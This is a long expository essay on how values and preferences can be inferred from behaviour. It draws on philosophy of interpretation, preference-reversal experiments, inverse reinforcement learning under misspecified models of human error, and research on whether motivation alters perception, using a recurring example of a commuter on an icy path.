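Davidson held a similar view. To know what a speaker's sentence means, an interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, and vice versa. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he broke this circle by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, an assumption known as charity, which he regarded as constitutive of interpretation. His paper *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) draws an analogy with decision theory, which the commuter example illustrates. Her choices imply that p × h is about 1 if the time saved is worth 2. She might think she has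 a 10% chance of slipping and mind a fall by 10 units, or think the chance is 5% and mind it by 20. Many modellers apply charity without using the name, by assuming that she knows the true chance, 10%, which gives h = 10.

But charity brings in the interpreter's own values. Lewis expected the objection that these values are only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His more careful version of the principle requires only that some common set of basic values could roughly explain both Karl's desires and ours, given what each of us believes. Karl could still have learned to like raw eel under this version. But if a commuter enjoys the danger of the ice, a charitable modeller would still be inclined to conclude that she underestimates the danger instead.

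Lewis came to think he had set up the problem too narrowly. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called it "unduly individualistic" to consider Karl without others of his kind. A modeller can likewise use knowledge of other walkers to interpret one of them. This makes it unlikely that a single commuter secretly wants to fall, but it wouldn't help if the modeller had mistaken everyone's desires for their opposites.

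### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

All these positions are easier to hold if a person's choices fit together. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to show that they often don't. They asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

| | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
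| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time. They had to imagine that they owned each bet and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers come from a single underlying value, a student should ask more for the bet he chose. Over six pairs with no bets in common, the answers came out like this:

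| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. The opposite reversal was rare.

Careless answers can't explain this. Suppose that each student has one true favourite in every pair, which is the safe bet with probability p, and that he sometimes slips, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in the table, read row by row, then

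p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29 here, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, slips would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but their actual shares were 42.5% and 3.1%.

According to the psychologists, people process the bets differently in the two tasks. A student setting a price starts with the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but a student choosing between the bets has no such starting point. The safe bet needs almost no adjustment from $4, while the long shot needs a large one from $16, and people don't adjust enough.

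A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The size of the possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets, and the size of the prizes did the reverse. Participants priced each bet by naming the most they would pay to play it, which held down their prices for long shots, and reversals fell to 51% of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet.

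In a third experiment, fourteen students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and priced each bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They still reversed in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

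After the third experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed students who had chosen one bet but priced the other higher, and tried to talk them out of it. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had always chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, but his final prices were 400 for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. She walked him through a money pump. He pays her 550 points for the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that back to her for 401. He has lost 149 points and owns neither bet, and they can start again. He agreed that his answers "ain't so good" and that he might change something. But he wouldn't have been happier playing the long shot, and he didn't feel that 399 was the right price for it.

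Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused.

### What the reversals do to each position

Even a behaviourist has to count the student's prices as behaviour. In the third experiment, a random offer decided whether he sold each bet or played it, so naming a price committed him to a set of choices. He priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, yet he picked the safe bet. No single utility for each bet fits both the prices and the choice. The behaviourist can remove the contradiction by letting utility depend on the task. But then the student's prices no longer predict his choices, and a main use of a utility function is to predict one kind of behaviour from another.

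Mentalists can say more, because they can point to two different mental processes. Some students mentioned only the odds when they explained their choices and only the prize when they explained their prices. But Dietrich and List argue that we should believe in whatever our best theories need, unless we have reason to doubt those theories, and the reversals are a reason to doubt any theory that gives people one fixed ranking of bets. A mentalist can still say that people construct a preference when asked for it. There would then be a fact about how a student reached each answer, but perhaps none about which bet he preferred beforehand.

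Dennett's view accommodates these results most easily. The reversals are regular, so a description that mentions the task picks out a better pattern than one that doesn't. The experiment was also designed to find where a simpler pattern fails, because the bets in each pair had nearly equal average payoffs. If one bet had offered ten times the prize at the same odds, the students would presumably have both chosen it and priced it higher, so "they want to win more" remains a good description of them.

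In Lewis's terms, no set of desires makes both of the student's answers rational. Lewis wrote that when nothing satisfies all the principles, there can be several compromises, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. The student's interpreter has to count either the choice or the price as a mistake, and the average payoffs of 386 and 385 points give little reason to pick one over the other.

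### Values at different levels of description

In *Humans aren't agents*, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, considers how changing a thermostat's surroundings changes what we would say it wants. The thermostat switches on a furnace when its sensor reads below a set temperature, so we could say that it wants the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upstairs rooms, the thermostat does nothing about them, and it now behaves as if it only wants the downstairs to be warm. We can keep correcting the description to cover more situations. Eventually we are left saying that the thermostat "wants" to send a signal when a voltage is low, and the word "wants" adds nothing.

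Steiner thinks that each description of a person's values works within some range of environments, and that none of them gives the person's true values. He uses himself as an example. In his ancestors' environment, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. He also eats Doritos when they are in front of him, so a better description is that he wants tasty food. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave as if he wanted more heroin, and predicting this takes anatomy and chemistry. *The AI is the model* makes the same point against the hope of extracting a utility function that is separate from a person's planning and reasoning.

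A commenter replied that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, so we already assume that people have wants when we discuss what we should build. Steiner accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, but denies that any privileged rule leads from a person's physical state to what they want.

The argument still allows some levels of description to be better than others. "Wants tasty food" predicts everything that "wants fruit" predicts, and also that Steiner will eat Doritos, while predicting his lunch from a chemical description would take far too much computation. By Dennett's standard, "wants tasty food" may well be the best description. But the most predictive description isn't necessarily the one to act on. An assistant that used it to stock Steiner's kitchen would buy Doritos, and he might wish it had used "wants fruit" instead.

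### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as if they could be wrong about what they want. Someone might say, "I thought I wanted this job, but I was just following a script." The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks seriously. In their account, people hold beliefs about their own values, and rewards such as pleasure and disgust are the evidence for those beliefs.

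They give the example of eating escamoles. The first taste is pleasant, so the eater concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae, and disgust lowers his estimate of how good they are. Learning that they are healthy raises the estimate again, without any feeling of reward, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued, so he partly discounts the disgust.

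Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained overnight and an independent 50% chance that the sprinkler ran, and that either would wet the pavement. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained rises to 46%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, it falls back to 30%. In the same way, a built-in aversion to insects makes disgust weaker evidence about what the eater values.

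Wentworth and Lorell say that people reason as if true values exist, but don't conclude that they do. Wentworth compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television. No real apple exists, but viewers can still learn about it and predict how it will look next. If half the screen turned blue, they would attribute the change to the television, not the apple.

A critic replied that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture. If someone stops enjoying singing while they are ill, the illness may be hiding what they value, or they may value singing only when they are well. Wentworth answered that even perfect data can leave uncertainty about a hidden quantity, so two people with different starting assumptions may read the same rewards differently. This fairly describes ordinary statistics, but it means two such people might never agree.

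### Two models of one student

Suppose a modeller is building an assistant that will pick a bet for the student in the transcript. Two models fit all his answers. In one, he prefers the safe bet, and the large prize distorts the prices he puts on the bets. In the other, he prefers the long shot, and the near-certainty of winning distorts his choices.

A strict behaviourist would treat these as one theory and have the assistant do whatever the student does in the task at hand. The assistant would pick the safe bet for him and ask 550 points for the long shot. It would also pay 550 points for the long shot, so he would lose 149 points a round to anyone who ran the money pump.

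A mentalist would say that one of the models may be wrong and would look for other kinds of evidence. Two existing pieces of evidence favour the model with distorted prices. The student said he'd be happier playing the safe bet, and the second experiment suggests that people neglect possible losses when they set prices. Lewis's principle of charity also favours this model, since overlooking a loss is an easy mistake to make. If two models satisfied all his principles perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had missed a principle.

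Dennett would let the modeller choose whichever pattern is more useful. He had prediction in mind, where a modeller who chooses badly loses a bet. Here the student bears the consequences of the assistant's mistakes, so a useful model has to serve him well. Deciding what serves him well again raises the question of which of his preferences deserve weight.

Steiner would treat neither model as the true one. He suggests that an AI may have to learn from people how they model themselves, so the assistant could ask the student which of his answers he considers the mistake. Steiner also expects any such model to fail in sufficiently unfamiliar situations, so the student's judgement about these bets might be a poor guide to decisions about his pension.

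On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the modeller should give each model a probability and keep learning, much as the student does about himself. The student could play both bets a few dozen times and see how he feels about them. But playing might also give him a taste for long shots, and the modeller couldn't tell from his reactions alone whether he had discovered a preference or acquired one.

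## What happens when the model of human error is wrong?

Suppose a fall would really cost the commuter 20 units, because she would be sore for weeks. On a cold morning she is thinking about her first meeting, so she gives this later harm only half its weight. She knows that her chance of slipping is 10%, and the time saved is still worth 2 units to her. When she chooses, the short path's advantage feels like

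2 − 0.1 × (0.5 × 20) = 1

so she takes it on 73% of days. A modeller who assumes softmax choice without this bias solves 2 − 0.1 × h = 1 and concludes that h is 10, half the true figure.

The model will still predict her walks well. If sand halves the chance of slipping, the advantage she feels rises to 1.5, as the model predicts. Comparing her walks before and after the sand gives h = 10 again, because her bias shrinks the harm by the same factor both times.

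The error matters once someone uses the model to advise her. By her own values, the gritted path is better whenever the chance of slipping is above 10%, but an app that assumes h = 10 would recommend the short path until the chance reaches 20%. On a day with a 15% chance, the short path is 1 unit worse for her. Without the app, she would take it 62% of the time and lose 0.62 units on average. If she followed the app, she would take it every time and lose the full unit, because the app's advice has the same bias as her own choices but none of their randomness.

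This is a case of misspecification, where the assumed model of how people choose differs from how they actually choose. More data from the same situation only makes the modeller more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the modeller initially considers h = 10 and h = 20 equally likely. In a model without the bias, h = 20 would mean she takes each path half the time. After 100 walks, 73 of them short, Bayes' rule gives the true value, h = 20, a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

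### Christiano's goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that unlimited data and computing power wouldn't solve this problem. He imagines a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem", is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version wide open.

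The commuter's table would contain every walk she might take and everything she might say about it, but it wouldn't show which entries were mistakes. Researchers usually choose between models by checking which predicts better, but that doesn't help here because a commuter with h = 10 and no bias walks exactly like one with h = 20 who gives later harm half its weight. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because an assistant can't do better than copy her, mistakes included, unless it can identify which parts of her behaviour to discard.

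Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a modeller needs assumptions about human error, and Christiano argues that the right ones would be very hard to write down. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he doubts that describing how those decisions depart from rationality is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which few people would accept as a statement of their values.

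He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. But the commuter's walk is a very narrow task, and one ordinary bias still halved the estimate of h. A simple error model is safe for a narrow task only if people's biases in that task don't affect the quantity the modeller wants to know.

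### Writing biases into the planner

Researchers had already begun to add particular biases to the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) studied inverse reinforcement learning for people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kt) of its full value, so the first steps of delay matter most. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

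*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* illustrates the consequences with a gym. Joining costs 1 unit, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth this much to someone who hasn't joined yet:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

So they join, but once they are members, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they don't do it. A modeller who assumes exponential discounting has to treat the unused membership as a random error or conclude that people value membership itself.

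Only exponential discounters never change their minds in this way. For anyone else, it is unclear which policy is best, because they wanted to exercise when they joined and now want to go home. The paper proves that such people's behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the optimal policy, even if the modeller knows exactly how they discount.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, by learning the planner and the reward function in two separate steps. The method did only slightly better than assuming softmax. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that Shah's group attributed this to their neural network being more brittle than exact planning. Chan and colleagues therefore used exact planning in small simulated worlds to find out how much a correct model of bias could help.

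### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of each state to a perfect planner:

V(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) (R(s, a) + γ V(s′))

The maximum is over actions a, and the sum is over next states s′. Each bias comes from changing one part of the equation.

| Part changed | How it changes | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Becomes a softmax | Noisy choice |
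| Transition function T | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Transition function T | Likely outcomes seem nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| Reward R | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Becomes the larger of the two | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discount γ | Falls, or planning stops after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

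The commuter's neglect of later harm belongs in the last row.

All the people in the study were simulated, because inferences about a real person can't be checked without knowing their true reward function, which nobody does. In 20 small random worlds, each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions. When the modeller knew the bias exactly, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

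In a simulated driving task, a driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much they favour speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the same two cars whatever their reward function, so a modeller who watches them typically gives the true one a probability of 25%, the same as a guess. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merge otherwise, so watching them raises the probability to 50%.

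The commuter's wavering is similarly useful because it shows how much better the short path is, which a perfect planner's walks would not. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a softmax policy reveals it completely.

The modeller has to know which bias a person has. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax for people with other biases, the inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A modeller who assumes softmax would conclude that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. Some of the error probably came from assuming a β of 10, which treats most moves as deliberate. With a lower β, the modeller would have drawn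 weaker conclusions from the same mistakes.

In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave better inferences than assuming softmax. If the commuter's modeller guessed that she gives later harm 70% of its weight, the estimate of h would be about 14, which is still too low but closer to 20 than 10 is.

### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person can depart from each standard planner before the inferences fail. Call the planner that the modeller assumes f, the person's actual planner g, and the true reward function R\*. With unlimited data, the modeller sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R that satisfies

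f(R) = g(R\*)

The assumed planner f is robust to misspecification with g if every R that the modeller could find in this way is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f can produce any policy that g can, and that the modeller would find a reward function equivalent to R\* if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R\* to have the same best policies, which is enough for an app that only recommends the best route. The stricter one requires R and R\* to rank all policies in the same order, which an app needs if the best route might be closed.

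| Assumed planner | People it can misdescribe and still find the best policies | People it can misdescribe and still rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Softmax | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Softmax choosers with a different β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Maximum-entropy choosers with a different level of randomness |

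The softmax row is fairly generous under the weaker standard. Suppose a man takes the better path on 60% of days, however much better it is. A modeller who wrongly assumes he is a softmax chooser will infer an advantage of 0.4 for the better path every time. The app will recommend the right path, but the modeller won't know how much better it is.

The short-sighted commuter falls outside that row. When her chance of slipping is 12%, the gritted path is better for her by 0.4 units, yet she takes the short path on 69% of days. Maximum-entropy choosers can also fall outside it, because they may take a worse action with high probability if it leaves more options open. Even mistaking one standard model for the other can therefore lead to wrong advice.

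Although a wrong β only rescales the rewards in the table, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in practice it can bias the learning signal or lose it. The theorem allows rewards of any size, but real methods often limit them. If the commuter's modeller assumed a β of 0.1 and capped the short path's advantage at 5 units, the model could predict that she takes it at most 62% of the time, so no permitted reward function would fit her actual rate of 73%. Villin and colleagues therefore treat a wrong noise level as a harmless rescaling only if the rescaled reward stays within the permitted range.

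### Small mismatches and large errors

A nearly correct model of human behaviour is not guaranteed to give nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for models whose discount rate or transition function is slightly off, although in 2022 they had expected the opposite. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for functions that rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount rate or the transition function, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

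The result about discounting depends on rewards that cancel at one discount factor but not at another. For example, two reward functions might be identical except that the second includes a loan, which adds 990 units now and subtracts 1,000 one step later. At γ = 0.99 the loan is worth nothing, so both functions produce the same behaviour. At γ = 0.98 it is worth 990 − 980 = 10 units, which may be enough to change the best action. A larger loan would have the same effect with a smaller error in γ.

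Getting the commuter's chance of slipping wrong can cause the same problem. If the chance is exactly 10%, her walks fit a value of 2 for the short path and a penalty of 10 for a fall, but they also fit a value of 101 and a penalty of 1,000. If the chance is really 11%, the second pair makes the short path 9 units worse than the gritted one.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred ranking. Softmax predicts that the commuter takes the short path 50.25% of the time if its advantage is 0.01, and 49.75% if its advantage is −0.01. Few modellers could tell these two rates apart, though they imply opposite advice. This result is less alarming than it first appears, because the distance measure ignores how much is at stake, and here the wrong advice would leave her almost no worse off.

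These are worst-case results, so a single badly matched pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. A commuter with values of 101 and 1,000 would almost abandon the short path if the chance of slipping rose by one percentage point, but few people's choices are that sensitive to a small change in risk. Skalse and Abate accept that a modeller who can rule out such functions in advance, for example by considering only simple ones, may recover a guarantee. The true reward function must still be among those that remain.

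This helps to explain why Chan and colleagues found that approximate models were often good enough. Each simulated person had one of at most 64 reward functions, with rewards on a short scale, which excluded the extreme functions behind the theorems. How well approximate models would work for real people depends on which reward functions a modeller can safely rule out.

### People who learn, look ahead and fall short

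Recent work has relaxed some of the standard assumptions, including the assumption that people already know what they like. A commuter in her first icy winter may not know how much she minds falling until she has fallen. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees what a learner does but not the rewards the learner receives. They give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering a taste for thrillers.

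How much an observer can infer about rewards from watching a learner depends on how the learner chooses actions. A "no-regret" learner does as well in the long run, on average, as someone who took the best action from the start. An observer can do well at finding the best action by assuming that it is the learner's most recent one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the others. A second kind of learner chooses by softmax, using estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then recover the size of the rewards from how often the learner has taken each action, if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards.

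This can take a long time. Suppose the commuter takes each path equally often on her first 100 walks, and from then on takes the short path 73% of the time. After 200 walks, she has taken the short path 61.5% of the time overall, which implies an advantage of about 0.47 for it. After 1,000 walks, the implied advantage is still only 0.88. The guarantee also requires her estimates to approach the truth. If she gave later harm half its weight every winter, the observer would end up with the same wrong h as before.

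In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people always plan equally far ahead. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but sum its rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate component estimates how much weight each planner should get in each situation. They tested the model on 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred planning depths also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement, which is some evidence that they reflect real differences between people.

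Yet the model learned a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method. This isn't surprising, because the researchers weighted every planner equally when learning the reward and only then estimated which planner people use where. The richer model predicts people better, but the study gives no evidence that it represents their values more accurately.

A third approach limits the size of people's errors without describing the errors themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. The method finds every reward function that respects each person's limit, then intersects these sets for several people who share the same aims. Adding people can shrink the resulting set but never enlarge it. The set can shrink to the right reward functions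 even if nobody is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrations cover enough of the alternatives and the declared limits are tight. The paper also constructs cases in which this method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error.

For the commuter, suppose someone vouches that she loses at most 0.3 units a day through her mistakes when the chance of slipping is 10%. Let A be the short path's true advantage. She takes the gritted path 27% of the time, so if A is positive, she loses 0.27 × A a day on average, and A is at most 1.11. If A is negative, she loses 0.73 × |A| by taking the short path the rest of the time, and A is at least −0.41. This range is less precise than the modeller's wrong estimate, but it contains the true value, zero.

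The right limit is hard to know. On a day with a 15% chance of slipping, the short path's true advantage is −1 and she loses 0.62 units through her choices. A limit of 0.3 would then rule out the true value, and nobody could discover this without already knowing how much she minds falling.

### Are richer error models better?

Adding a bias to the model of the commuter at first makes the estimate of h less certain. If w is the weight she gives to later harm, we can infer from her walks only that w × h is 10. She might have an h of 10 and no bias (w = 1), or an h of 100 that she mostly ignores (w = 0.1). That uncertainty is still better than being nearly certain of the wrong value.

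Fixing w without good evidence is dangerous. Suppose h is 10 and the commuter isn't short-sighted, but the modeller has read about short-sightedness and sets w to 0.5. On a day with a 15% chance of slipping, the app would send her along the gritted path and leave her 0.5 units worse off. If she does have the bias and the modeller omits it, the app leaves her 1 unit worse off. If these are the only two possibilities, the app doesn't need to decide which model is true. It should recommend the gritted path once the probability that she has the bias is above one third.

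Correcting for one bias can also make the estimate worse if a second bias offsets it. Say the commuter gives later harm half its weight but also believes that slipping is twice as likely as it is. Her two errors cancel, so a modeller who assumes she makes neither error gets the right answer, h = 20, but one who knows only about the first would infer h = 40.

Some apparent biases come from gaps in the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) points out that a doctor's sensible decision can look like an error if the records omit something the doctor saw. A richer error model would attribute such a decision to a bias and then correct for that bias.

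A richer error model is therefore most useful with observations that can separate the bias from the values. The council could ask the commuter to commit to a path the evening before, when the time saved and the harm are both in the future. If she halves the value of everything in the future and h is 20, the short path's advantage is 0.5 × (2 − 0.1 × 20) = 0, and she would choose it half the time. If she has no such bias and h is 10, she would choose it 73% of the time, as she does in the morning.

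If her evening and morning choices did differ, the modeller would have good evidence that she is inconsistent. Treating the morning choice as the mistake would still be a judgement about which choice reflects what she values. She might reply that the evening choice is the mistake, because when she is sitting by the fire she forgets how cold the longer walk is.

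## Do values change what people perceive?

So far, the modeller has assumed that a change in what the commuter values does not affect p, her estimate of the chance of slipping. Suppose a café on the short path starts giving her a free coffee worth 1 unit to her. With p at 10%, h at 10 and β at 1, the path's advantage rises from 1 to 2, and softmax predicts that she will take it 88% of the time. But perhaps the coffee also makes the ice look safer to her, lowering p to 8%. The path's advantage is then 3 − 0.08 × 10 = 2.2, and she takes it 90% of the time. A modeller who still assumed that p was 10% would conclude that the coffee is worth 1.2 units to her.

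Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether wanting something changes how the world looks.

### Four places where a value could act

Between the ice and what the commuter says about it, her wish for coffee could make a difference in four places:

- *Looking*: she watches the café window and never looks down at the pavement.
- *Attending*: her eyes rest on the pavement, but her mind is on the coffee.
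- *Interpreting*: she looks at the patch and attends to it, but it looks wet to her instead of icy.
- *Reporting*: the patch looks icy to her, but she tells her husband that it seemed fine.

Nobody disputes that desires affect where people look. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) points out that anyone who wants to see darkness can close their eyes. That changes the input to vision but not how the visual system processes it. The controversial claim is that a desire can change how the visual system interprets the same light.

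### Coins, letters and seals

In 1947, the psychologists Bruner and Goodman had children adjust a circle of light until it looked as big as a coin. The children made the circle larger for coins than for worthless cardboard discs of the same size, and poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. The study started a movement called the New Look, which held that people's needs and values shape what they see. But later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the coins from memory, and they found no effect for many other valued objects. Critics also suggested that poor children were less familiar with coins, and by the 1960s most psychologists had lost interest in the New Look.

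*See What You Want to See* (Balcetis and Dunning, 2006) revived the idea. In the first study, students smelled a glass of fresh orange juice and a lumpy green "veggie smoothie", and learned that a computer would decide which one they had to drink. For some, a letter meant juice and a number meant the smoothie, and for the rest it was the other way round. The screen then showed, for 0.4 seconds, a figure that could be read as a B or a 13. After a fake computer crash, the experimenter casually asked whether anything had appeared.

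| | Reported B | Reported 13 | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoping for a letter (25 students) | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Hoping for a number (38 students) | 9 | 23 | 6 |

Of the 50 students who reported a character, 41 reported the one that would get them the juice. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people saw a drawing that could be a seal or a donkey. Either sea creatures or farm animals meant pleasant food, and most people reported the animal that would get them that food.

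The students may have seen a B and said "13" to avoid the smoothie. Balcetis and Dunning therefore added measures that are harder to fake, including eye tracking and a word-recognition task. These supported the original result and make lying an unlikely explanation. But a student could sincerely report a B because she happened to look at the part of the figure that most resembles one.

By 2016, Firestone and Scholl had counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thought, desire or emotion on perception. They argued that none gave compelling evidence of a change in visual processing, and they listed six mistakes that could explain the results. One mistake is to test only whether an effect appears where a theory predicts it, and never whether it disappears where the theory predicts it should. They illustrated this with El Greco, who painted oddly long human figures. Art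 historians once supposed that an eye defect had stretched everything he saw, but it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled and his figures would have had normal proportions.

Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have just thought about something unethical they did. In the original study, people rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. People still chose a darker patch, so the effect couldn't come from how the room looked. This test works only when a distortion would affect the measuring scale as much as the thing measured, so it can't be used to check whether a thirsty student really saw a 13.

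### Why a biased report doesn't show a biased percept

Many researchers have tried to separate perception from reporting with signal detection theory. Suppose the commuter judges whether the pavement is icy or just wet from its shine. The shine she perceives averages 7 for icy pavement and 5 for wet pavement, and in both cases it varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 1.2. She says "icy" when the shine she perceives exceeds a threshold of 6.

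Let H be the share of icy mornings on which she says "icy", and F the share of wet mornings on which she wrongly says it. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The theory then defines two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The first, d′, measures her sensitivity, or how well she tells ice from water. The second, the criterion c, measures how reluctant she is to say "icy". Researchers have often interpreted a change in d′ as a change in perception and a change in c as a change in reporting.

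That reading of c is a mistake. A wish to take the short path might make the commuter require a shine of 6.8 instead of 6 before she says "icy", or it might leave her threshold at 6 and make all pavement look duller by 0.8. Both would change c by the same amount.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 57% | 7% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Duller-looking pavement | 57% | 7% | 1.67 | 0.67 |

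The last two rows are identical, although she sees things differently only in the last. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this argument in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. When they simulated observers whose perception was distorted by the arrowheads, c changed but d′ did not. Simulating a change in the observers' threshold instead gave similar numbers.

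The two explanations do predict different results if the distortion affects only one of the two things to be told apart. If hope made ice look duller but didn't change how wet pavement looked, the commuter's d′ would fall. Witt and colleagues expect this when the task is to detect whether a signal is present, because an absent signal cannot be distorted.

### Reaching the welcome conclusion sooner

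Reaction times provide more information than answers alone. A drift-diffusion model represents a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person answers when it reaches one. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves. A person can be biased because the total starts nearer to one boundary, which mainly affects quick answers, or because the drift rate is shifted towards that boundary, which affects slow answers as well.

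Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, used such a model to study conclusions that people want to be true. In their online game, 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. The television factory made 60% televisions and 40% telephones, and the telephone factory made the reverse. Players could watch for as long as they liked before judging. They gained points for a correct judgement and lost points for a wrong one.

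Each player had also "invested" in one type of factory. They won points whenever they were in that type and lost points whenever they were in the other, whatever they answered. So they had a reason to hope for that type but no financial reason to say they were in it.

Players nevertheless favoured the factory they hoped for. They misjudged 31% of the undesirable factories and 25% of the desirable ones, and they watched fewer items before reaching the conclusion they wanted. They also needed slightly weaker evidence for it. The share of televisions at which players were equally likely to give either answer was about 2.5 percentage points lower when they hoped for a television factory.

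The best-fitting model contained both kinds of bias. On a scale where 0.5 is halfway between the boundaries, players started at 0.512, slightly nearer the welcome answer. The drift was also stronger when they were in the desirable factory, and 87% of players individually showed this effect. The bias in drift matters more in practice because watching for longer doesn't remove it. A repeat of the study with 92 people gave the same pattern.

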